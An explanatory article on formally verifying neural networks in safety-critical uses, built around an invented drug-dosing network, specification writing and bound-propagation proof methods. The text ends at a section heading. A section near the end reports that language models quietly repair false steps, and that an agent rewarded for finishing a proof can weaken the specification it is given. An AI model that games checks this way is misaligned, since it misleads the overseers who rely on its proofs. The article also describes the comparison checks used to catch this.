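# Formal verification of AI systems in safety-critical uses: proving that a system keeps within its limits

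## What a proof about an AI system claims

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. It developed around computer chips and conventional software, and Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all use it, as Wing noted in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). Over the past decade researchers have applied it to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of this work concerns neural networks in uses where one wrong output can injure someone, such as aircraft collision avoidance, driving and drug dosing.

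The field is still small. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2020 and mid-2025 and kept 46 studies. They found that the methods are hard to apply to large networks and that few had been validated in real-world settings.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a proof of this kind as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions. This is a narrower claim than "the system is safe", and anyone who has to approve a system needs to know both the guarantee and the assumptions.

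### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

Take an invented system that recommends a single dose of a drug, in milligrams, from two numbers: the patient's weight and the level of the drug already in the blood. The hospital requires, for now, that no recommended dose exceed 1,200 mg. The developer claims that the system meets this requirement for weights from 50 to 100 kg and drug levels from 0 to 20 mg per litre. That set of inputs is the operating range. (The numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy and have no clinical standing.)

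A tester runs the system on chosen patients and checks the doses. With two inputs, weight and level, steps of 0.1 give about 100,000 combinations, which a computer can test quickly. Real systems have more inputs. The antibiotic-dosing network that Sirman, Conway and colleagues built for *Vancomycert* (2026) takes five (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), and a hundred values of each make ten billion combinations. Testing all of them would still cover only the points on the grid. A proof also covers the points in between, just as algebra shows that x² is never negative without trying particular values of x.

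A network can be accurate on average and still make unsafe predictions. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, trained networks on records from people with type 1 diabetes to predict their blood glucose. The predictions were accurate on test data. The researchers then used a formal method to check whether more insulin, all else equal, always lowered the predicted glucose, and networks trained in the standard way failed the check. They attribute the failure to the fact that people take large doses of insulin just before meals, which raise their glucose, while the records include the insulin but often omit the meal. A controller that relied on such a prediction might give insulin to someone whose glucose was already too low.

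Tests can also expose this sort of fault if someone designs them to. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, changed the insulin plans of simulated patients and found that when background insulin changed, several forecasters got the direction of the glucose change wrong in more than 90% of cases. But tests cannot show that no fault remains. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

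### What a neural network computes

A reviewer can also check ordinary software by reading the code. They can find the line that caps the dose and check that nothing bypasses it, but a neural network has no such line.

A network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (weights), adds them up, adds one more fixed number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The commonest choice in verification work is ReLU, written max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and afterwards they usually stay put. Suppose the invented dosing network has two neurons:

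- A = max(0, 10 × weight − 40 × level)
- B = max(0, 40 × level − 400)
- dose = A + B

For a 70 kg patient with a level of 5, A is 700 − 200 = 500 and B is zero, so the dose is 500 mg. Giving more to heavier patients and less to patients with drug already in the blood looks reasonable, but neuron B oddly adds to the dose once the level passes 10. A 50 kg patient gets 100 mg at a level of 10 and 400 mg at a level of 20.

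A reader can see what a network with two neurons computes, but this soon becomes impossible as networks grow. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs and three ReLU neurons. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and plainly computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −0.1, and its function is much less clear. It gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so a tester might conclude that it also computes the larger input, at least approximately. But for −3 and −2 it gives 0.07, although the larger input is −2.

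The *Vancomycert* network is small by current standards, with 192 ReLU neurons in its two hidden layers and about 9,000 weights and biases. Each neuron is either on (positive sum) or off (zero), and each pattern of on and off gives a different formula for the dose. There are up to 2¹⁹² patterns, a number with 58 digits. Wing describes a deep network, crudely, as a complex structure of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. Every step is open to inspection and uses exact arithmetic, which makes proof possible, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading the code line by line.

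### A model, a specification and a proof

Every claim of formal verification has three parts: a mathematical model of the system, a specification (the requirement written as a precise logical or mathematical statement), and a proof that the model meets the specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, split the model into the system itself and its environment. Dalrymple and colleagues call the part that describes the outside world the "world model". The model can leave out the environment when the requirement concerns only the number that the network outputs, as the 1,200 mg limit does. If the requirement concerns the drug level in the patient's blood, the model must also include equations for how a dose affects that level.

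Those equations may not fit the patient. Sirman and colleagues worked with vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys when its level is too high and fails to cure when it is too low. They modelled the body as a single volume that the drug leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration. More accurate models exist, but they chose this one because it made the proof tractable. If a patient clears the drug more slowly than the equations assume, the patient may get an overdose even though the theorem is true. The model of the network can also be inaccurate, since many proofs treat its arithmetic as exact, while real hardware rounds the results.

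The specification can also be wrong by leaving out something that matters. The invented network keeps every dose in its operating range below 1,200 mg, as a later section proves. But it also recommends 400 mg for a 50 kg patient whose level is already at the top of the range, and the specification permits that. The main theorem in *Vancomycert* has a similar gap, because it sets a maximum drug level but no minimum. A network that recommended almost nothing would satisfy it while the infection went untreated. I expect these are the errors that an approver with clinical knowledge is best placed to catch, since finding them takes no mathematics beyond reading the statement.

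Finally, software produces the proof, and software can have bugs. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver they used on the network could invalidate their result. They combined a proof about the network with a proof about the drug level over time. They wrote the second proof in a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs and a small trusted core checks them. That proof assumes the result about the network, because the tool that links the two proofs does not yet produce a certificate that the proof assistant could recheck.

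### Proved, violated, unknown

A verification tool returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the requirement holds for every input in the operating range. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, a specific input for which the system breaks the requirement. If the hospital had set its limit at 900 mg, a 100 kg patient with no drug in the blood would be a counterexample, since the invented network recommends 1,000 mg. "Unknown" means that the tool ran out of time or that its calculation was too rough to decide. For example, a calculation showing only that the dose stays below 1,400 mg does not establish whether it stays within a limit of 1,200 mg. An approver should not read such a result as weak evidence in either direction.

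A method is sound if it never reports a false requirement as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Many practical tools give up completeness for speed, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, note that incomplete methods handle large networks better. Bollig proves that a procedure exists that always reaches an answer for ReLU networks and requirements built from linear inequalities. However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case.

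The yearly competition for these tools penalises wrong answers far more than it rewards correct ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to prove it. The organisers could check its counterexample by running the network on it, but had no such quick check for a verdict of "proved".

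### Where a guarantee can sit

Developers can put a guarantee in four places, and what it promises about the dose depends on which they choose.

A proof about the trained network would guarantee that every dose it outputs, for any patient in the operating range, is at most 1,200 mg. Work on training or design aims to make the limit hold from the start. For example, the last step of the *Vancomycert* network is a ReLU, so the network cannot output a negative dose, whatever its weights. Training a network towards a requirement makes it more likely to comply, but a proof is still needed. The closed loop consists of the controller and the patient, with each dose changing the next measurement. A proof about this loop would guarantee that the drug level stays under a ceiling throughout treatment, provided the equations fit the patient. A guard is conventional software that checks or corrects the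 network's output before it takes effect. It would guarantee that no dose above 1,200 mg reaches the patient, even if the network is faulty.

The guard is the easiest of these to argue for, since people can review its few lines of ordinary code. But if it cuts a recommended dose of 5,000 mg to 1,200 mg, the result meets the limit and may still be the wrong dose.

### Proof and stated failure rates

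Some certificates for AI systems look like proofs but allow a certain number of failures. Suppose a developer tests a system on n patients, drawn independently from the population that will use it, and a fraction r of the doses exceed the limit. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the true failure rate by r + √(ln(1/α) / 2n), with confidence 1 − α. For 10,000 patients, no failures and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1.2%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which builds a certification scheme on this inequality, calls such bounds notoriously conservative. An exact calculation for zero failures gives a bound of 0.03%. Even at that rate, a hospital that gives 10,000 doses a month could expect up to three above the limit. There is also a 5% chance of drawing a sample for which the true rate is higher than the bound.

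A limit on the average failure rate still allows failures to be concentrated in one group. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally demanding proof with a faster estimate that lets through, on average, at most a chosen fraction of bad cases. This guarantee does not extend to any particular input, class or subpopulation. If patients under 55 kg made up 2% of the hospital's intake, an overall failure rate of 1% could mean an overdose for half of them. A proof over the whole operating range rules that out because it does not depend on how common each kind of patient is.

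*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, argues that proof and statistical methods involve different trade-offs, so proof is not simply the stronger of the two. A proof holds for every case in a model that somebody has written down, while the statistical methods the survey considers need no such model but assume that future cases resemble the sample. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course. It assumes a probability distribution over the inputs and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. This range has no sampling error, but it is only as reliable as the assumed distribution.

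A proof's guarantee also becomes probabilistic when the world model may be wrong. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covering n steps then supports a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a dose every 12 hours over two weeks, n is 28, and an ε of one in a thousand gives a lower bound of about 97%. ε has to come from evidence about patients, because it cannot be derived from the proof.

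## Writing a dose limit as a statement that can be proved

The 1,200 mg cap in the invented example is easy to state, but it ignores how much of the drug is already in the patient's blood. The hospital wants to avoid overdosing the patient, and someone has to turn that requirement into a formula before a verification tool can use it. Most of the decisions involved in writing the formula are clinical.

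### From a sentence to a formula

The work takes five steps.

1. Name the hazard. Suppose the drug becomes toxic when its concentration in the blood is too high.
2. Choose the measured quantity and its units. Here it is the concentration in milligrams per litre (mg/L). Doses are total milligrams, and never milligrams per kilogram of body weight.
3. Fix the operating range. The system must work for patients of 50 to 100 kg whose concentration before the injection, c, is anywhere from 0 to 40 mg/L.
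4. State the limit. The concentration must not exceed 40 mg/L after the injection.
5. State the assumptions. The drug spreads at once and evenly through 50 litres, whatever the patient's weight, and the patient gets none from anywhere else.

Under these assumptions a dose of D mg raises the concentration by D/50 mg/L. If f(c) is the dose that the system recommends at concentration c, the limit says that c + f(c)/50 ≤ 40, which rearranges to

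f(c) ≤ 2000 − 50c

The new limit allows 1,500 mg at a concentration of 10 mg/L and 500 mg at 30 mg/L. At 30 mg/L, the old cap would have allowed 1,200 mg and raised the patient's concentration to 54 mg/L. The wider operating range also matters, because the two-neuron network breaks the new limit at 30 mg/L, where it recommends 800 mg. Its developer had made no claim about concentrations above 20 mg/L.

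The system does not receive c itself. It receives a sensor reading m, and if the sensor can be off by up to 2 mg/L, the true concentration lies anywhere between m − 2 and m + 2. The limit has to hold in the worst case, m + 2, so the requirement becomes

f(m) ≤ 2000 − 50(m + 2) = 1900 − 50m

The uncertainty lowers the largest permitted dose by 100 mg at every reading. At a reading of 38 the only permitted dose is zero, and at 39 the formula permits only doses of −50 mg or less, because the patient's true concentration could already be 41 and no injection can lower it. A tool that checked this limit for readings up to 40 would therefore report a violation for any network that never outputs a negative dose. The hospital can fix the specification by restricting the operating range to 0 to 38 and adding a separate rule for higher readings, for example that the system recommends nothing and calls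 a clinician.

### Zero milligrams meets the limit

A system that always recommends 0 mg satisfies the limit at every reading from 0 to 38. Adequate treatment therefore needs its own requirement. Suppose the drug works only if the concentration after the injection is at least 20 mg/L. The worst case is now the low one, m − 2, which gives

f(m) ≥ 1000 − 50(m − 2) = 1100 − 50m

At a reading of 10, the dose must now lie between 600 and 1,400 mg. A perfect sensor would widen this range to between 500 and 1,500 mg, and each mg/L of sensor error narrows that range by 100 mg. With an error of 10 mg/L, only one dose meets both requirements, and with a larger error none does. The hospital can work this out with algebra before anyone trains a network.

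### Kinds of requirement

A requirement can be written as an inequality between the reading and the dose, or in other forms. Each form alone allows some bad behaviour, so specifications usually combine them.

| Kind | Example for the dosing system | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | f(m) ≤ 1200 | 1,200 mg at a reading of 30 |
| Relation between input and output | f(m) ≤ 1900 − 50m | No treatment at all |
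| Monotonicity | If m₁ ≤ m₂, then f(m₁) ≥ f(m₂) | 5,000 mg for everyone |
| Local robustness | For readings within 0.5 of 20, the dose stays within 50 mg of f(20) | A wrong dose at 20, and anything at other readings |
| Rule over time | At most 3,000 mg in any 24 hours | All 3,000 mg at once |

Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. It is useful when clinicians agree on the direction but not the number. Kushner and colleagues checked glucose predictions for monotonicity. The two-neuron network would fail such a check because it gives more drug as the level rises past 10.

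A network is locally robust at a given input if small changes to that input do not change its answer, or change a numerical answer only slightly. This property suits image classifiers because nobody can write a formula for what a stop sign looks like, but a slightly altered picture of one should get the same label. It is a weak requirement for dosing because a robust network can still give consistently wrong doses.

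A rule over time involves many outputs, and tools for networks mostly check one output at a time. Engineers therefore look for a requirement on the single output that is strong enough to imply the rule. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the example of a car in a crosswind. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The requirement on the network is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

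|output + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

A solver can check this for a particular network. Separately, a proof in a proof assistant shows that any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the car on the road forever. The argument for the dose limit has the same two parts on a smaller scale. The rearrangement above shows that any system with f(m) ≤ 1900 − 50m keeps the concentration at or below 40 after one injection, so the tool only has to check that a particular system satisfies the inequality.

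### Writing the requirement for a machine

Most tools for neural networks read requirements in a format called VNN-LIB, and a new version came out in 2026. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line that gives the version, the dose limit looks like this:

```
(declare-network dosing
  (declare-input  x real [2])    ; weight in kg, reading in mg/L
  (declare-output d real [1]))   ; dose in mg

(assert (>= x[0] 50.0))
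(assert (<= x[0] 100.0))
(assert (>= x[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= x[1] 38.0))
(assert (> d[0] (- 1900.0 (* 50.0 x[1]))))
```

The last line states the opposite of the requirement because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the competition's tools treat a specification as the description of a counterexample. The tool looks for a patient in the operating range whose dose is over the limit, and if it shows that none exists, it has proved the requirement. This makes some mistakes dangerous. If an author swapped the 50 and the 100, the specification would describe patients who weigh at least 100 kg and at most 50 kg. No such patient exists, so the tool would find no counterexample and report the limit as proved for any network.

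The older version, 1.0, had no precise grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers ended up accepting incompatible variants of it. It also assumed one network with one block of inputs and one block of outputs, so users could not directly state monotonicity, which compares two runs of the same network on different readings. They got around this by merging two copies of the network into one file, but then the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Version 2.0 lets users declare a second network equal to the first, and solvers can reuse results about one copy for the other. Sources disagree about whether version 1.0 could express a limit that depends on the reading, such as 1900 − 50m. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the features it lacked, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions offer the same arithmetic operations.

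The word "real" in the query is also new. It explicitly allows the solver to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the hardware rounds. To make a claim about the rounded arithmetic, an author writes a type such as float32 instead. Version 1.0 could not express this distinction. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a 2.0 version, and tools fell back on 1.0 when they did not recognise a construct.

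VNN-LIB describes only the network. Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues' language, also connects the network to the system around it. The user writes once that the dose stays within the limit for every input in the range. Vehicle turns this statement into a training objective that penalises violations, queries for a solver, and a statement that a proof assistant can use in a proof about the patient. It supports the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In the earlier work that Daggitt and colleagues know of, researchers joined the solver's proof about the network to the proof about the surrounding system by hand on paper, so no mechanical check guaranteed that the solver had proved what the other proof assumed.

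Both languages distinguish kinds of number, but neither has a type for units. In the query above, "mg" appears only in comments, which the tool ignores.

### The 38-fold overdose

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was due to take one pill of the antibiotic Septra. He swallowed 38½, had a seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered. A wrong unit caused the overdose, according to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), a review of a book on the computerisation of health care by the UCSF physician Robert Wachter. A pharmacist had asked the doctor to correct her order to 160 mg. The ordering software kept the last unit used, which was milligrams per kilogram, so the 160 she typed became 160 mg/kg. At 160 mg a pill, 38½ pills contain 6,160 mg, which implies that the boy weighed about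 38.5 kg.

The software's safeguards flagged the dose each time, but a person always kept it, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government patient-safety site PSNet, recounts that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". It also reports that clinicians override the vast majority of warnings from ordering systems, and that the monitors in one hospital's intensive care units produced 187 warnings per patient per day. The last check was a barcode scan, which compared the pills with the order. When the nurse scanned the first pill, the system confirmed that 39 pills was the intended dose, as The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes.

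A fixed cap on the total dose in milligrams, even one as high as 1,600 mg, ten times the intended dose, would have caught the error if nobody could override it. A limit on the number the doctor typed would have missed it, because 160 was the right number. A proof about a dosing network can miss the same error. If the network outputs 160 and the next program reads this as 160 mg/kg, the theorem about the network is still true even though the dose is wrong. The limit therefore has to apply to the amount the patient receives, after every conversion.

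Time units need the same care. In 1994 the journalist Betsy Lehman died after a doctor ordered 4 grams of a cancer drug per square metre of body surface "over four days". The doctor meant 1 gram per square metre each day, but PSNet reports that she received 4 grams per square metre each day.

Epic (2024), which makes the records software that UCSF used, warned hospitals in a safety notice that a certain sequence of edits could leave an order with no calculated dose. In the notice's example, a 4 kg patient should get 0.1 mg/kg of oxycodone, or 0.4 mg. The pharmacist's screen checks that the order includes a weight, but not that it includes a calculated dose. When a nurse then scans a 5 mg cup, the software fills in 5 mg. The inequality f(m) ≤ 1900 − 50m can be checked only if there is a dose to compare, so the specification also needs a clause requiring every order that goes through to have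 a calculated dose.

### Checking the specification itself

A proof cannot show that the specification itself is wrong, so other methods are needed to find such errors. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates three of them for Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in the language Rust. All three also apply to the dose limit.

One method checks whether a specification is empty, meaning that no input satisfies the operating range or that the limit forbids no output. This check would detect the swapped 50 and 100.

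Another method is to check the specification against examples. A clinician labels pairs of readings and doses as acceptable or unacceptable, and the developer checks whether the specification gives the same results. At a reading of 20 the limit is 900 mg, so the specification should allow 700 mg and reject 1,200 mg. If the clinician also labels 0 mg as unacceptable, the developer will find that the specification allows it because it sets only an upper limit and no minimum.

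The remaining method checks by proof whether two versions of the specification imply each other. If one engineer writes 1900 − 50m and another forgets the sensor error and writes 2000 − 50m, the comparison shows that the second version is weaker. Wang and colleagues used this method to find problems that examples had missed. Among verified programs whose specifications passed the tests on examples, only 63.2% had specifications that the researchers could prove equivalent to the reference specification. A failed proof does not establish a real difference, though, and the reference can be the faulty one. The researchers selected 61 of their 762 references for review and judged 36 possibly defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it matched.

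### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write specifications as well as proofs, and in 2026 several groups measured how often the specifications are right. Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 programs that models had written together with their specifications. Of those that Verus verified, only 42.3% passed all three checks without a flag. Some flags are false alarms, so the share of correct specifications may be higher. One verified program was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection. Its specification required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed the answer [9].

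*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from the verification company Runtime Verification, cites similar results. In one benchmark, models described existing software in a formal language with nearly perfect syntax, but only about 46% of what they wrote conformed to the code. In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, a proof assistant. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

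Models also tend to repair mistakes without mentioning them. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues (2026) altered correct steps of mathematical reasoning and gave them to eight systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. All four systems trained specially for the task often turned a false step into a true statement, while general-purpose models did so much less. One altered step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion became provable, just as any dose limit is provable for patients who weigh both over 100 kg and under 50 kg.

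*LeanSide* (2026), which tested a system that checks students' proofs, found the same tendency. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student's mistake kept the statement from compiling, and the system revised it until it compiled. In a hospital, a model that corrected a wrong unit in a dosing protocol this way could produce a correct formula while staff kept using the faulty protocol.

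The risk grows when the same AI agent writes both the specification and the proof, because an agent rewarded for finishing the proof can make its task easier by weakening the specification. One safeguard is to fix the specification beforehand and compare it with the version the agent returns. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which used another program verifier, at least two researchers independently compared the files given to the models with those the models returned. They marked each requirement as equivalent, strengthened, weakened or other, and checked whether the model had changed the program.

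## Proving a bound on what a network can output

To prove a dose limit, most tools compute an upper bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to prove the limit, they split the problem into smaller ones. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works.

The network from the first section breaks the limit 2000 − 50c at a concentration of 30 mg/L, so the developer needs another. The new one has a single input, the concentration c in mg/L:

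- P = max(0, 40 − c)
- Q = max(0, 20 − c)
- dose = 45 × P − 20 × Q

Assume for now that the sensor is perfect and that c can be anything from 0 to 40. The margin is the limit minus the dose, and the network meets the requirement if the margin is never negative.

| c (mg/L) | Dose (mg) | Limit (mg) | Margin (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,150 | 1,500 | 350 |
| 20 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |
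| 30 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network passes at these five concentrations. A proof has to cover all the others too.

### Interval arithmetic

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that a network's outputs cannot exceed. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, replaces every number with a range.

1. The input c lies between 0 and 40, so 40 − c lies between 0 and 40, and 20 − c lies between −20 and 20.
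2. After ReLU, P lies between 0 and 40, and Q between 0 and 20.
3. The dose, 45P − 20Q, therefore lies between −400 and 1,800.
4. The limit, 2000 − 50c, lies between 0 and 2,000.

The worst margin these ranges allow is 0 − 1,800 = −1,800, so the verdict is "unknown". The calculation is correct and proves that no dose exceeds 1,800 mg, but it compares the largest possible dose with the smallest possible limit. No patient has both, because the limit falls to zero only at 40 mg/L, where the dose is also zero.

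Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network twice. It can be enough to prove a fixed cap on the output, and many tools use it for a first rough estimate. It works poorly for a limit that changes with the input.

### Keeping the concentration as a symbol

A better method carries c through the calculation as a symbol. Since 40 − c is never negative in the operating range, P is exactly 40 − c, and the margin becomes

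margin = 2000 − 50c − 45(40 − c) + 20Q = 200 − 5c + 20Q

P is a stable neuron, meaning it stays on (or off) across the whole operating range, so it needs no approximation. Q is unstable because it is on below 20 mg/L and off above that.

To find the worst margin, the tool replaces Q with a straight line that never rises above it. Any line of the form α(20 − c) will do, as long as the slope α is between 0 and 1. Two choices give very different results:

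- With α = 1, Q is at least 20 − c, so the margin is at least 600 − 25c. This falls to −400 at c = 40 and settles nothing.
- With α = 0, Q is at least 0, so the margin is at least 200 − 5c. This falls to 0 at c = 40 and never below, which proves the requirement.

In general the worst value is −400α, so only a slope of exactly 0 proves this limit.

Early tools chose the slope by a fixed rule. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called CROWN. It uses slope 1 if the neuron's range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and slope 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. The range for Q is −20 to 20, so the rule gives slope 1 and the proof fails. The rule uses only the neuron's own range, but the best slope depends on where the margin is tightest, which here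 is at 40 mg/L, where Q is zero.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, made the slope adjustable. Their method, α-CROWN, calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. In the example, lowering α by 0.1 raises the bound by 40. Starting from 1 and moving by at most 0.4 at a time, α goes to 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the bound rises from −400 to −240, −80 and 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so the search can stop at any point without producing a false proof, though a bad search can leave the verdict at "unknown".

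Some proofs require a line above the neuron instead. Suppose the hospital wants proof that the dose is never negative. Q is subtracted in the formula for the dose, so the tool needs an upper bound on Q. The tightest line above Q is (40 − c)/2, so the dose is at least 45(40 − c) − 10(40 − c) = 35(40 − c), which is never negative. Interval arithmetic could only show that the dose was at least −400 mg.

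In a deeper network, the tool works back from the output to the input, replacing each unstable neuron with a line. Each line depends on the neuron's range, which the tool finds by applying the same method with that neuron as the output. The slopes of the lines in early layers therefore affect the ranges in later layers.

Xu and colleagues unexpectedly found that this can give α-CROWN tighter bounds than linear programming, the standard way to optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. A linear program finds the best bound for fixed ranges, while α-CROWN narrows the ranges as it improves the final bound. α-CROWN also runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), unlike linear programming solvers. Even the original CROWN could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

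### Splitting the question

For many networks no choice of slopes is good enough. The tool then uses branch and bound, which splits a question into smaller ones until bounds can settle each of them. Suppose a tool is stuck with slope 1 and a bound of −400. It can split the range at c = 20, where Q switches off:

- From 0 to 20 mg/L, Q is exactly 20 − c. The margin is 600 − 25c, which is at least 100.
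- From 20 to 40 mg/L, Q is exactly 0. The margin is 200 − 5c, which is at least 0.

Neither piece contains an unstable neuron, so both results are exact, and together they prove that the limit holds. In a larger network, the tool keeps splitting the pieces whose bounds are still negative. It stops when it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

This network meets the limit only if the sensor is perfect. If the sensor can be off by 2 mg/L, the same split shows a violation. The limit is then 1900 − 50m for readings m from 0 to 38. For readings above 20 the margin is exactly 100 − 5m, which falls to −90 at 38, where the network recommends 90 mg and the limit is 0.

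Splitting also proves the 1,200 mg cap for the first section's network, which adds A = max(0, 10 × weight − 40 × level) and B = max(0, 40 × level − 400). Over the full operating range, interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 1,000 mg for A and 400 mg for B, and their total of 1,400 mg is above the cap. Splitting the range at a level of 10 gives a tighter bound. At or below 10, B is zero and A is at most 1,000 mg. Above 10, A is at most 600 mg and B is at most 400 mg. The dose therefore never exceeds 1,000 mg.

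That proof split the range of an input, which works well when there are few inputs. A network that takes a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Tools for such networks usually split on neurons instead, with one piece where the neuron is on and one where it is off.

When the tool assumes that Q is on, it replaces Q with 20 − c, which makes the margin 600 − 25c. Plain bound propagation still gives a worst case of −400, because it covers the whole range up to c = 40 even though Q is on only when c is at most 20. This is easy to fix with one input, but in a deep network the condition "this neuron is on" involves many inputs and does not translate into a simple range for each. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation can fail to reach an answer even after splitting every neuron. They used linear programming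 for the pieces that this method could not settle.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the condition in the bound itself. In the piece where Q is on, 20 − c is never negative. Subtracting any non-negative multiple β of it can therefore only lower the margin:

margin ≥ 600 − 25c − β(20 − c)

With β = 25, the terms in c cancel and the bound is 600 − 500 = 100, the exact answer for that piece. The tool searches for β as it does for α, and again every permitted value gives a true bound. If a piece contains no inputs, for example because it requires c to be both below 20 and above 30, suitable multipliers push the bound up without limit, so the tool can discard the piece.

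The gain in speed was large. On one image classifier, an earlier method that solved a linear program for each piece took an average of 2,368 seconds per question and left 36% unsettled after an hour. β-CROWN took 118 seconds and left 3% unsettled, while examining about 200 times as many pieces. (The figures for the earlier method come from its own developers, so the hardware may differ.)

Splitting also settles many questions that a single bound cannot. For a network that reads handwritten digits, CROWN proved local robustness for 1% of test images, in a tenth of a second each. β-CROWN with splitting proved it for 70.5%, in about 21 seconds each. The true figure was at most 76.5%, because the network misclassified the remaining images or the researchers found counterexamples for them.

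### Writing the network down exactly

The methods above start with an approximation and refine it. A tool can also describe each neuron exactly and pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming does this with a variable δ for each unstable neuron, where 1 means on and 0 means off. If a neuron receives a sum x between l and u, and outputs y, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give these constraints:

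- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u × δ
- y ≤ x − l × (1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

For Q, x is 20 − c, l is −20 and u is 20. If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal 20 − c. If δ = 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then requires c to be at least 20. The solver minimizes 200 − 5c + 20y and finds a minimum of 0, at c = 40.

Such a solver usually starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. It then splits on δ where it has to, so it also does a kind of branch and bound. How much splitting it needs depends heavily on l and u. Suppose the developer had no tighter values for Q than −1,000 and 1,000. The encoding would still be exact, but the initial linear program would allow Q to be 490 at c = 40, where it is really 0, and so a dose of −9,800 mg. With −20 and 20, the initial linear program is enough to prove that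 the dose is never negative. Tools therefore run bound propagation before they call an exact solver.

Satisfiability solving expresses the problem as a logical formula, which can include arithmetic. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver either finds values that make the formula true or shows that there are none. Here the formula describes a counterexample: c is between 0 and 40, the margin is negative, and either Q is on and equals 20 − c, or Q is off and equals 0. If Q is on, c must be at most 20, but a negative margin requires c to be above 24. If Q is off, a negative margin requires c to be above 40. Both cases are impossible, so no counterexample exists.

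Every unstable neuron adds a choice between on and off. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these choices make the search grow exponentially, while the rest of the network consists of linear formulas that standard solvers handle easily. Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

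### The aircraft networks of 2017

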